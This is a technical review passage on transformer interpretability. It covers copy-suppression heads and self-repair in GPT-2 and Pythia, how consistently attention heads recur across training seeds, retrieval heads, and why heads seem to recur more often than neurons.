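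Backup heads contribute to self-repair differently. They normally copy little because the name movers' output keeps them from attending to "John", but they begin to copy it when the name movers are removed. The following invented example shows how each group contributes to the score.

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Copy-suppression heads | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
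| Backup heads | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Everything else | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Total score | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

If a component $c$ after the name movers contributes $x_c$ to the score in the intact model and $y_c$ after their removal, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. The copy-suppression heads in the example account for 0.8 out of 2.0, or 40%. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39%.

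They also replaced what these two heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts about other names. Both heads then paid almost equal attention to "John" and "Mary", so their preference for "John" depends on the name movers. The explanation is still incomplete, because the part of the name movers' output that predicts "John" accounted for slightly less of this preference than the rest of their output.

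In the invented example, removing the name movers lowers the score by only 1.0, although they contributed 3.0. A researcher who relied on this ablation would underestimate their importance by two thirds. Removing the copy-suppression heads would raise the score by 1.5 and make them look harmful, even though L10H7 reduces the average loss on ordinary text. The two heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 no longer suppresses "John", L11H10 has more to suppress.

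Self-repair is a particular problem for comparisons between models. Ablating heads that do the same thing in two models could have very different effects if later heads compensate in one model but not in the other. Differences in ablation results are therefore weak evidence that the heads themselves differ.

### The same type with the opposite effect

McDougall and colleagues tested where each of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium attends, using only the model's weights. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly suppressed the right answer in the indirect-object task. This agreement is good evidence that the type recurs, because the indirect-object result depends only on the model's behaviour.

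They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. These models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout, so copy suppression requires neither a shared matrix nor dropout. However, the evidence for Pythia comes from the heads' scores on the two tasks, not from an analysis of their circuits.

Tigges and colleagues followed copy-suppression heads through the training of Pythia models. The heads appeared after about the same number of training tokens in each model size, but they formed at different speeds and reached different strengths. Surprisingly, they helped with the indirect-object task by suppressing the name that appears twice, which is the wrong answer, whereas in GPT-2 small they suppress the right one. The researchers explain that in Pythia both names are already strongly predicted before these heads act, and the heads suppress the more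 repeated one.

The same mechanism can therefore help or harm performance on one task, depending on which name the earlier layers predict. A search for heads that lower the right answer's score would find copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 but miss them in Pythia.

### Why they form

McDougall and colleagues offer three hypotheses, which they describe as speculative:

- The heads might prevent overconfidence. Raising the probability of a token from 98% to 99% reduces the loss very little if the token is right, but makes the loss larger if it is wrong. L10H7 raises the entropy of GPT-2 small's predictions and reduces its overconfidence more than any other head does, although this could be a side effect.
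- They might correct naive copying. Early heads could learn to repeat words from the context too readily, and later heads could then learn to correct them.
- They might correct a side effect of using one matrix to embed and unembed. In such models, the vector for the current token also raises the logit of that token, as if the next token were likely to be the same. This can't explain copy suppression in Pythia, but might explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 models.

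To test the second hypothesis, they suggested checking whether negative heads form along with copying heads. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran a similar test in *Copying Before Suppression*. They gave Pythia models the indirect-object task throughout training and found that the models did worse than chance for a period. After 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was steadily falling. The same dip appeared in nine more runs of this model with different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

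Copying was at least partly responsible. Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads whose output seemed to favour the repeated name, then replaced that output with its average over prompts without a repeated name. The score improved in all three model sizes they studied in detail. When they changed the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, so the heads were copying.

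They then identified the head that most suppressed the repeated name at the end of training and traced it back to the dip. The table shows the head's attention to the second mention of the repeated name and the effect of replacing its output with an average in the finished model.

| Model | Head | Attention during the dip | Attention at the end | Fall in score without the head | Accuracy without the head |
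|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.009 | 0.934 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.062 | 0.336 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.014 | 0.527 | 1.59 | 99% |

In Pythia-160M, the head's attention to the repeated name rose from 0.009 to 0.849 within 1,000 steps of the dip, just as the model began to recover. Dahiya and Blondin also moved the finished head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final scores in Pythia-160M, 68% in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. Most of the signals that the head responds to must therefore have been present in the early models before the head learned to use them.

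The naive-copying hypothesis predicts this order of events, but the order doesn't show that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that testing this would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether suppression changes too. In the HAPAX experiment, which comes closest to such a test, Şahin and colleagues stopped rewarding correct copying and found that more of the strongest prefix-matching heads suppressed the token they attended to.

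Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two GPT-2 runs with different seeds. At step 1,500, removing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect on the score. By the end of training, removing it lowered the score by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other. The suppressing head differed between the runs. Dahiya and Blondin did not compare the two heads' behaviour on ordinary text, so it is unclear how closely they match.

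### Partial matches and newer models

Some heads have only part of the mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found one in another GPT-2 small model, trained at Stanford. Like L10H7, it suppressed the correct name less after they removed the name movers. But it normally attended equally to both names, whereas L10H7 favours the one that the name movers predict. *Forbidden Facts* reports a similar case in Llama-2.

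*Forbidden Facts* (2023) uses OV circuits to show that the ten heads that mattered most for withholding a forbidden word generally suppressed the tokens they attended to. Their attention patterns, however, varied widely. One head outside the circuit both attended to the forbidden word more and suppressed it more than one head in the circuit did.

A head that suppresses copying only weakly should still count, because the three steps don't require a particular strength. A head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, but doesn't attend to them because the model predicts them, is harder to include. It could be lowering them for many other reasons, and it would not produce the self-repair seen in GPT-2 small, which depends on attention falling when the prediction weakens. By this standard, the heads in GPT-2 medium are convincing examples, those in Pythia are probable, and those in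 Llama-2 are doubtful.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, gave models a false statement and then asked them to complete the same statement, as in "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers multiplied the attention from heads L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word by ten, the model gave 5,274 true answers. Larger models may also divide copy suppression by topic.

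The heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. To check whether they detect falsehoods, Campregher and colleagues repeated the test with true statements, and strengthening the heads made the model less accurate. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 small repeated the true answer less than 70% of the time, and so did Pythia-6.9B when they strengthened similar heads.

Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, instead describe heads of this kind as copy regulators, which penalise copying false statements and reward copying true ones. For L10H7, general suppression fits the weights better, since the head lowers the logits of most tokens in the vocabulary when it attends to them. The evidence from Pythia-6.9B is less clear. Campregher and colleagues found two heads in that model that favoured the false word for some categories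 of answer and the true one for others. Another head, L20H18, strongly opposed the false word in general but had almost no effect when the answer was an organisation. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the strongest heads varied between categories in size but not in direction. Dotsinski and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the effect of altering such heads depends on the model's architecture, the topic and the wording of the prompt.

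For models released in 2025 or later, the closest evidence comes from Gemma 3. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined five heads in the 12-billion-parameter version that help make the original answer less likely when a prompt is negated. Restoring their outputs from the prompt without the negation shifted the balance between the original and alternative answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the shift was 29.5% for five selected heads and 12.0% for random ones. For one head in the larger model, restoring only what it drew from the answer's own tokens in the prompt made the original answer about 14% more likely. That head therefore makes a word less likely partly by attending to it, as L10H7 does, but the experiment did not test whether it attends to the word because earlier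 layers predict it.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. Both attention and MLP layers contribute, and the effect occurs on nearly all tokens, including ones that involve no copying. GPT-2 lacks this effect but has the clearest copy-suppression heads, so the two phenomena must be at least partly separate. A head in a newer model could oppose an earlier prediction as part of this general correction, without detecting a repeated word. Opposition alone is therefore not enough to identify a copy-suppression head in these models.

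## How closely whole sets of attention heads agree between training runs

Researchers picked out induction, successor and copy-suppression heads because they were recognisable, so these heads can't show how closely two models' full sets of heads agree. A fair test has to score every head, including the ones nobody understands.

In February 2026, Bali and colleagues compared whole sets of attention heads between small GPT-style models that differed only in their seed. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before. The basic method appeared earlier in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), which scores a head by finding the head in another model with the most similar attention weights, using correlation or one of two other measures.

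### Scoring every head

Attention weights are easier to compare between models than most other internal values, because the weight from "sat" to "cat" means the same thing in any two models reading the same prompt. Here are invented attention matrices for the prompt "the cat sat". $A$ belongs to a head in one training run, and $B$ and $C$ belong to two heads in the same layer of another run. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among itself and any earlier tokens.

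$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&0.1&0\\0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.2&0.7&0.1\end{pmatrix}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Bali and colleagues write each matrix as a single list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. $A$ and $B$ both attend mainly to the previous token, and their similarity is 0.99. $C$ attends mainly to the current token, and its similarity to $A$ is 0.54, so $B$ is the better match for $A$.

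With real models, they average the similarity over all the prompts before choosing the best match, so a head keeps the same partner for every prompt. The stability of head $i$ in run $m$ is its best similarity in each of the other $N-1$ runs, averaged over those runs:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\left(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $j$ indexes the heads in the same layer of run $n$. If a head's best matches in three other runs scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, its stability would be their average, 0.88. As with excess correlation, a head can have a high average even if one run has no close counterpart, and two heads may have the same best match.

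The experiment covered 26 configurations and 1,210 trained models.

| Layers | Configurations | Runs of each | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | 24: 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, Adam or AdamW | 50 | 2 billion tokens |
| 12 (GPT-2 small) | 2: Adam or AdamW | 5 | 9 billion tokens |

AdamW is a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately from its other updates. The main test used 100 unfinished passages written by ChatGPT, such as the openings of stories, recipes and computer programs. Fifty runs per configuration is far more than any of the neuron studies used, but the largest model has only 124 million parameters and five runs per optimiser.

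### A dip in the middle layers

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the last layer. Heads in the same layer sometimes differed a lot in stability, so a layer's average can hide a mix of stable and unstable heads.

The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through the network. The most reliable evidence that depth matters comes from comparing the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models, because the 12-layer models also used different training text and a different tokeniser.

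Bali and colleagues tested whether the dip occurs because middle heads form in a different layer in each run. When they let each head match any head in any layer of the other run, stability rose only slightly and the dip remained. For most heads, the best match was at the same depth, although middle heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons also persist less reliably through training in the middle layers.

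Bali and colleagues then compared heads within a single model. Heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers were more distinctive. They present this as a second finding about middle heads, but it also raises a problem for the first. If all eight heads in a layer look alike, any of them will match any head in the same layer of another run, so the layer will score close to 1 even if no head has a specific counterpart.

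### What unrelated heads would score

Unlike excess correlation, head stability has no baseline for chance matches. Even unrelated heads would have a cosine similarity above zero. Attention weights are never negative, and every matrix has zeros in the same places because a token can't attend to later tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is always the same.

The table shows the similarity of some idealised heads that do different things.

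| Pair of heads | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attends only to the previous token, the other only to the current token | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One attends only to the previous token, the other evenly to all tokens so far | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Both put 80% on the first token; one puts the rest on the previous token, the other on the current token | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The last pair is the most worrying. The two heads take their useful information from different places, but they score 0.94 because both attend mostly to the first token. If only 60% of their attention went to the first token, they would still score about 0.7, the same as the least stable layer in the eight-layer model.

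First-token attention is very common in larger models. Xu reports that the first token is the most characteristic target for 43–78% of heads in models with about a billion active parameters. Specialised heads may also attend mostly to the first token on most text. A short prompt without repetition gives an induction head little to act on, and text without a list gives a successor head little to act on. If both then attend to the first token, they will appear to match.

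Different heads can look alike in practice too. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared heads in successive layers of BERT. The best-matching head had a similarity of about 0.8 to a head in the previous layer, and even the fifth-lowest of 16 heads reached about 0.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with head stability, because BERT reads text in both directions and so its attention matrices lack the zeros that all GPT-style matrices share. But they suggest that 0.8 would be a modest score for two supposed copies of the same head.

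Without a baseline, high scores are harder to interpret than low ones. The score of 1.0 in layer 1 could mean that heads have close individual counterparts, or that the layer is full of similar heads. The 0.70 in layer 5 is less ambiguous, because shared zeros and first-token attention can only raise scores, and a head with a nearly identical partner would score close to 1. So the results are fairly good evidence that many middle heads lack close matches in their attention patterns, but much weaker evidence that early and late heads have individual counterparts.

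The effect of prompt length is also partly arithmetic. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. In the second row of the table, the similarity of two unchanging heads falls from 0.68 to 0.30 over the same range because the longer matrix has more rows in which they can differ. Longer prompts may also reveal real differences, for instance because heads have more earlier words to attend to. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the attention matrix of a shortened prompt is the top-left corner of the full matrix. Scoring each row separately would therefore show whether heads disagree more at later positions, and by how much.

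A simple baseline would compare each head with heads that had read a different prompt of the same length. This would remove the similarity due to the shared zeros and the first token. It would also remove genuine agreement between previous-token heads, which attend to the same position whatever the words are, so a study would have to report scores with and without the correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) recommends, for the GPT-2 neuron study, a baseline that stays fixed across model sizes, because otherwise a change in the subtracted maximum can look like a change in universality. The same would apply to heads, since a layer with 16 heads has twice as many chances of a good accidental match as a layer with eight.

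### Weight decay

Training with AdamW instead of Adam clearly increased stability in the deeper models with MLP layers and in all the attention-only models, but made little difference in the two- and four-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity on new text was nearly the same with both optimisers. If the increase reflects better correspondence between heads, developers could use AdamW to make their models more alike internally with little loss in performance. Most developers of large models already use weight decay, so the AdamW runs are more relevant than the Adam runs.

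Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and head stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations they report for two-layer models are uninformative, because a correlation computed from two points must be 1 or −1.

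They suggest that the growth of weights during training makes heads unstable and that weight decay limits this growth. The smaller outputs of heads in the AdamW models support this explanation. But weight decay could also raise the stability score by shrinking the query weights. Smaller queries bring a head's attention scores closer together, so it spreads its attention more evenly. If weight decay shrank the queries to zero, every head in every run would attend evenly to all earlier tokens, and stability would be a perfect 1 even though the heads no longer selected anything.

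Weight decay may also increase attention to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that stronger weight decay led more heads to concentrate on the first token, until the decay began to harm training. The table of idealised heads shows that this alone would make unrelated heads more similar.

The 12-layer comparison has another flaw, because the AdamW runs used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs (0.0001 against 0.00005). The eight-layer runs used the same learning rate with both optimisers and still showed a clear gain, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. AdamW evidently makes attention patterns more similar between runs, but we won't know whether it also gives individual heads better counterparts until someone repeats the comparison with a baseline.

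### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

Bali and colleagues tested whether models can do without their unstable heads by setting the output of one head at a time to zero and measuring how much perplexity rose. They then calculated the correlation between the heads' stability and importance in each layer. The correlations tended to become more negative in later layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that unstable heads become more important with depth. They suggest that the most important components may be the hardest to find again in another run.

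The evidence for this is thin. Each correlation is calculated from the 8, 12 or 16 heads in one layer of one model. With eight heads, two unrelated sets of numbers typically have a correlation of nearly 0.4, positive or negative. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy.

Redundancy could also produce the pattern. A head that resembles its neighbours is likely to have a good match in another run, because that run probably has several similar heads too. But removing only that head may do little damage, as with near-duplicate neurons. Removing groups of similar heads together would help separate the two explanations.

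### What the heads write

Head stability compares only where heads attend, so an induction head and an anti-induction head could match perfectly despite their opposite effects.

Xu's experiments show that a shared attention pattern is poor evidence of a shared effect. In each of three models, he selected the five heads that attended most selectively to the correct name in the indirect-object task. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points in OLMoE 1B-7B, against 0.5 for random heads in the same layers, but raised accuracy by 7 points in Pythia 1B. Xu compared model families, so the results don't show that heads with matching patterns differ this much between seeds.

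In one analysis, Bali and colleagues did compare heads by their outputs. They measured how far apart each head's outputs were on different prompts, then placed heads with similar sets of distances close together on a map. Heads from different configurations grouped by relative depth. A head's outputs therefore seem to reflect its relative depth, but heads from the same depth can cluster without any two of them being counterparts.

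They also compared the residual stream between runs, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high when two models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, even if one model's coordinates are a rotated version of the other's. The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every type of model, and the choice of optimiser made no major difference.

The runs plausibly agree better on the residual stream than on individual heads, because heads can divide the same work differently and still produce a similar total. De Varda and colleagues likewise found that models share much more of their geometry than of their individual axes. But the size of the difference between the two scores means little, since CKA and cosine similarity are different scales. CKA also ignores rotations and compares a whole layer at once, while head stability requires each head to have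 its own match. A fairer test would apply CKA to the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

### Heads for ambiguous words

Another way to compare runs is to choose a task and look for the heads that perform it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott studied phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the first word shows whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. They measured how much attention each head gave from the ambiguous word to the first word. In the main version of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 placed 76% of its attention there on average. Disabling this head and another in the same layer made the model's representations of the words' meanings agree less well with human judgements. Disabling two other heads in the layer had a smaller effect.

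The researchers then repeated the search in nine training runs of the model, each with a different random seed. In every run, the largest changes in attention to the clue came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. A method that compares heads only within the same layer would miss the strongest head's counterpart in many pairs of these runs.

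Heads that score high in both runs might still be of different kinds. In the original phrases, the clue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word, so an ordinary previous-token head would also attend to it. Rivière and Trott checked this in the main model with phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb". Both layer 3 heads had seemed to pick out the clue in the original phrases, but in the new ones the head with the 76% score attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly".

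They did not run this check on the nine seeds. The strongest heads in those seeds may mostly be previous-token heads, which Trott found to split between the same two layers. The seed results are therefore better evidence about attention to a neighbouring word than about a special mechanism for resolving ambiguity. These results also show why the choice of prompts matters when scoring every head, because two heads can be indistinguishable on one set of prompts and clearly different on another.

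### One task, one head or five

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested what heads contribute to an answer instead of comparing their attention patterns. They gave a model pairs of indirect-object prompts with different correct answers, such as one in which Mary passes the salt to John and one in which John passes it to Mary. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from the second prompt. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, those heads were enough to carry the answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the model's preference in this way on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

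Ten runs of Pythia-160M, all with 144 heads, completed the original task with 91–99% accuracy but needed sets of different sizes.

| Heads in the smallest set found | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

The counts of one, two and three are exact, because He and colleagues tested every head individually and, where needed, every pair. In the last run, no pair was enough, but the search could have missed a set of three or four heads that was.

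The 90% threshold exaggerates some of these differences, because a head that succeeds on 91% of prompts counts as sufficient and one that succeeds on 89% does not. But it can't explain the extremes, since the best single head in one run succeeded on 99.4% of prompts and the best in another succeeded on only 23.6%. At least for this task, the second run has no head as effective as the best one in the first.

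Runs of GPT-2 small were more consistent. OpenAI's original model needed three heads, whereas five models trained with another recipe and differing only in seed needed two each. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient. The five models agree closely in how they divide the task, although this doesn't show that the two heads in one model match the two in another.

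Some of the variation between seeds may depend on when training stops. He and colleagues followed one Pythia run closely from step 20,000 to the end. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set they found changed size 12 times between successive checkpoints and ranged from one head to five. Two checkpoints of one model can therefore differ about as much as two seeds. Measuring how much the seed itself contributes would require comparing several late checkpoints from each run.

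### Agreement on the total

If runs differ in how they divide work among heads, they may still agree on how much attention each word receives from all the heads together. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured this total for the token at position $s$ as

$$a_s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h \sum_{d} A^{h}_{ds}\,\lVert W_O^h W_V^h x_s\rVert$$

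where $h$ runs over all the heads, $d$ over the positions that attend to $s$, and $Z$ makes the totals sum to one. Each attention weight counts in proportion to the size of the vector that the head would write from that token. A head that attends heavily to the first token but writes almost nothing from it therefore contributes little. The measure takes account of how much a head writes, but not of what it writes.

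The comparison covered ten training runs of each of five Pythia models, each run with a different seed. It used rank correlation after removing the average effect of a token's position. The figures show how well each run agreed with the average of the other nine runs of the same model.

| Pythia model | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

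Comparing a run with an average of several runs gives higher agreement than comparing two single runs, because averaging removes some of each run's peculiarities. Agreement between pairs of Pythia-410M runs was 0.90.

Maiorca and colleagues also included a control missing for head stability, a comparison across different documents. Across 67 models from many developers, each model's agreement with the average of the others was 0.87 on the same document and 0.02 when the average came from a different document. The agreement therefore depends on the words in the text rather than on a general tendency such as attending to the beginning.

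Maiorca and colleagues offer an explanation for the shared totals. They prove that if two models respond smoothly to small changes in their input and make similar predictions, each token must have a similar overall influence on the predictions in both. This influence differs from total attention, but the two had an average correlation of about 0.64 in the model the researchers examined most closely. The proof concerns only each token's overall influence, so two models could match perfectly on that and still divide the work among their heads in completely different ways.

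## Why neurons seem to recur rarely and heads often

Only 1–5% of the neurons in GPT-2-sized models have a close match in other training runs, whereas Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they tested with at least two layers. The first result is a share of all neurons, while the second shows only that each model has at least one induction head, so together they are limited evidence that training makes attention heads much more alike than neurons.

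### Each standard applied to the other side

When judged by type, neurons recur about as often as heads. Entropy neurons, for example, turned up in six model families. Gurnee and colleagues found both rare and frequent recurrence in the same five GPT-2 medium models. Few individual neurons matched, but the shift from prediction to suppression neurons was nearly the same in every seed.

Judged by share, the well-known heads are as rare as universal neurons, or rarer.

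| Type | Model | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor heads | Pythia-1.4B | 1 of 384 heads | 0.26% |
| Copy-suppression heads | GPT-2 small | 2 of 144 heads | 1.4% |
| Induction heads | Llama-3-8B | about 30 of 1,024 heads | 3% |
| Entropy neurons | GPT-2 small | 6 of 36,864 neurons | 0.02% |

Even if the successor head in Pythia-1.4B had a perfect counterpart in every other model, it would be only 0.26% of Pythia-1.4B's heads. Other heads, including unnamed ones, may also have counterparts, so the table doesn't show what share of all heads recur. Head stability comes closest to measuring this share, but Bali and colleagues set no threshold for a match, so there is no percentage for heads to compare with the 1–5% for neurons.

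The claim that head types recur across models also has more exceptions than it seems to. In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues picked GPT-2 large at random from the models without a successor head, so evidently at least one other model lacked one too.

### Few large parts and many small ones

GPT-2 small has 256 neurons for every head, so a given type should be easier to find among its neurons than among its heads. Suppose each neuron and each head had an independent one in 10,000 chance of developing into some type. At least one of the model's 36,864 neurons would be of that type 97% of the time, but at least one of its 144 heads would be only 1.4% of the time. The number of heads therefore can't explain why head types recur so reliably, and training must make some of those types very likely.

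One reason may be that only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. If a model repeats a name from earlier in the text, at least one head must have carried information about that name, and researchers can look for that head. No single neuron is necessary in this way, because a layer can spread a feature over many neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid and colleagues argue that each network mixes such features in its own way, which makes the neurons hard to match across networks.

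Heads are also much larger than neurons. A head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights and a neuron about 1,500, so a head is about as large as 128 neurons. Groups of neurons might recur more often than single neurons, although the research on such groups in vision networks gave mixed results.

### One job or everything a part does

The correlation between two neurons depends on everything they respond to, while the test for a head type usually checks a single task. For example, 200 of the 294 tokens in the lists used to test for successor heads are the numerals from "1" to "200" (not counting variant forms, such as tokens that begin with a space). A head that incremented only numerals could therefore pass the 50% cutoff even if it failed to map "Monday" to "Tuesday".

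Heads that pass the test can also perform differently on closely related tasks. Gould and colleagues tried their successor heads on Roman numerals, which they had left out of the test. The heads in the larger Pythia models did well, but the one in the original Llama-7B did not.

Two successor heads could easily fail the standard for universal neurons, which is a correlation of 0.5 after subtracting a baseline. In Pythia-1.4B, succession accounts for 27–38% of the successor head's reduction in loss, depending on the method of ablation. If two heads shared 38% of their variance because both increment tokens, and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be 0.38, which is below the threshold even before subtracting the baseline.

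### Which parts get a name

The order of work also affects how often neurons and heads seem to recur. Gurnee and colleagues first matched every neuron and then tried to explain the ones that had matches. Researchers who study heads have mostly started with an interpretable head in one model and then searched for similar heads in others, which leaves out heads with no obvious function.

Neurons would look much more universal if researchers had studied them the way they studied attention heads. For instance, someone who started with alphabet neurons in GPT-2 medium would have found a universal neuron for 18 of the 26 letters (69%).

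### Missing baselines

Studies of head types rarely include chance baselines like those in the neuron studies, so it is unclear how often an untrained model would pass their tests.

The missing baselines probably matter little for narrow definitions. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its prefix-matching score on a sequence of 100 tokens would be around 0.01, and even the best of 144 such heads would score far below the 0.8 of a strong induction head. The missing baselines therefore explain little of the contrast between neurons and the well-known head types, while the broad definitions and the selection of types explain more.

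### Retrieval heads and shared ancestry

Some heads recur only because one model is a modified copy of another. The clearest evidence comes from retrieval heads, which copy requested information from anywhere in a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified these heads by hiding a sentence, the needle, in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asking the model a question that only the needle could answer.

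In this test, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model generates that same token next. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 3 of the 12 tokens in a needle scores 0.25. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

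Every model tested, from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, had retrieval heads. Only about 3–6% of heads qualified in each model, while 45–73% had a retrieval score of zero. Masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. Masking retrieval heads also lowered a Mistral model's F1 score by up to 23.1% when it answered questions about recent news articles.

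Wu and colleagues chose models that could already find information in long texts, and only attention heads can move that information to later positions in the text, so it isn't surprising that every model had some retrieval heads. The more informative finding is that so few heads did most of the retrieval in such different models.

Counting models overstates the evidence, though. The 11 models that Wu and colleagues list come from only about six pretraining runs, because several are modified versions of others, such as a chat model fine-tuned from a base model or a version trained further on longer texts. The modified models use largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, with correlations above 0.8 between the scores of heads at the same positions. Fittschen and colleagues found the same for induction heads. A base model and its chat version should therefore count as one observation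 of a head type.

The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining recipes. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the correlation would probably be low even between two seeds of the same model. Suppose two models each have 32 layers of 32 heads, and each model has five retrieval heads in each of the same ten layers and none elsewhere. If the positions within each layer are random, the expected correlation is only about 0.11. Measuring how similar the heads are would first require matching them by what they do.

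High correlations are much more informative, because retrieval heads would be very unlikely to appear at the same positions in two independent training runs. Mixtral 8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model, has the same pattern of retrieval heads as Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that its developers started from Mistral 7B's weights, as Wu and colleagues presume.

### Different heads for different tokens

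The list of retrieval heads also depends on the text. Wu and colleagues noticed that some heads copied the whole needle and others only certain phrases. In one Llama-2 model, 12 heads were active in every test, while weaker ones were active in only some.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored heads separately for each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads performed retrieval at each token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. The researchers also measured the overlap between the active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average scores, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models.

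When Lin and colleagues widened the fixed set from 20 to 100 heads, the overlap in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.12. That is close to the maximum of 0.13 that 13 active heads can have with a set of 100, so the wider set contains nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues take the drop as a sign that even a broad fixed set misses most of the active heads, but the better reading is that the model has a fairly stable pool of about 100 retrieval heads and uses a different selection from it for each token.

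Masking the heads that were active at each token hurt retrieval much more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed ranking. The experiment's design partly explains this, because the researchers chose the active heads for attending to the right answer at that token. The result still matters for comparing models, because testing two models with different needles may produce different lists of retrieval heads even if the models work in the same way.

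### The same algorithm with different heads

Heads can change roles while the model's overall method stays the same. Tigges and colleagues showed this by tracking how Pythia models performed the indirect-object task over the course of training. In Pythia-160M, both the name-mover heads and the main successor head changed. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion, but the model did not get worse at the task.

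In the finished model, the method has three steps:

- Induction heads detect that one name has appeared twice.
- A second group, called S-inhibition heads, passes this information on to the name movers.
- The name movers then attend to the other name and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the repeated one.

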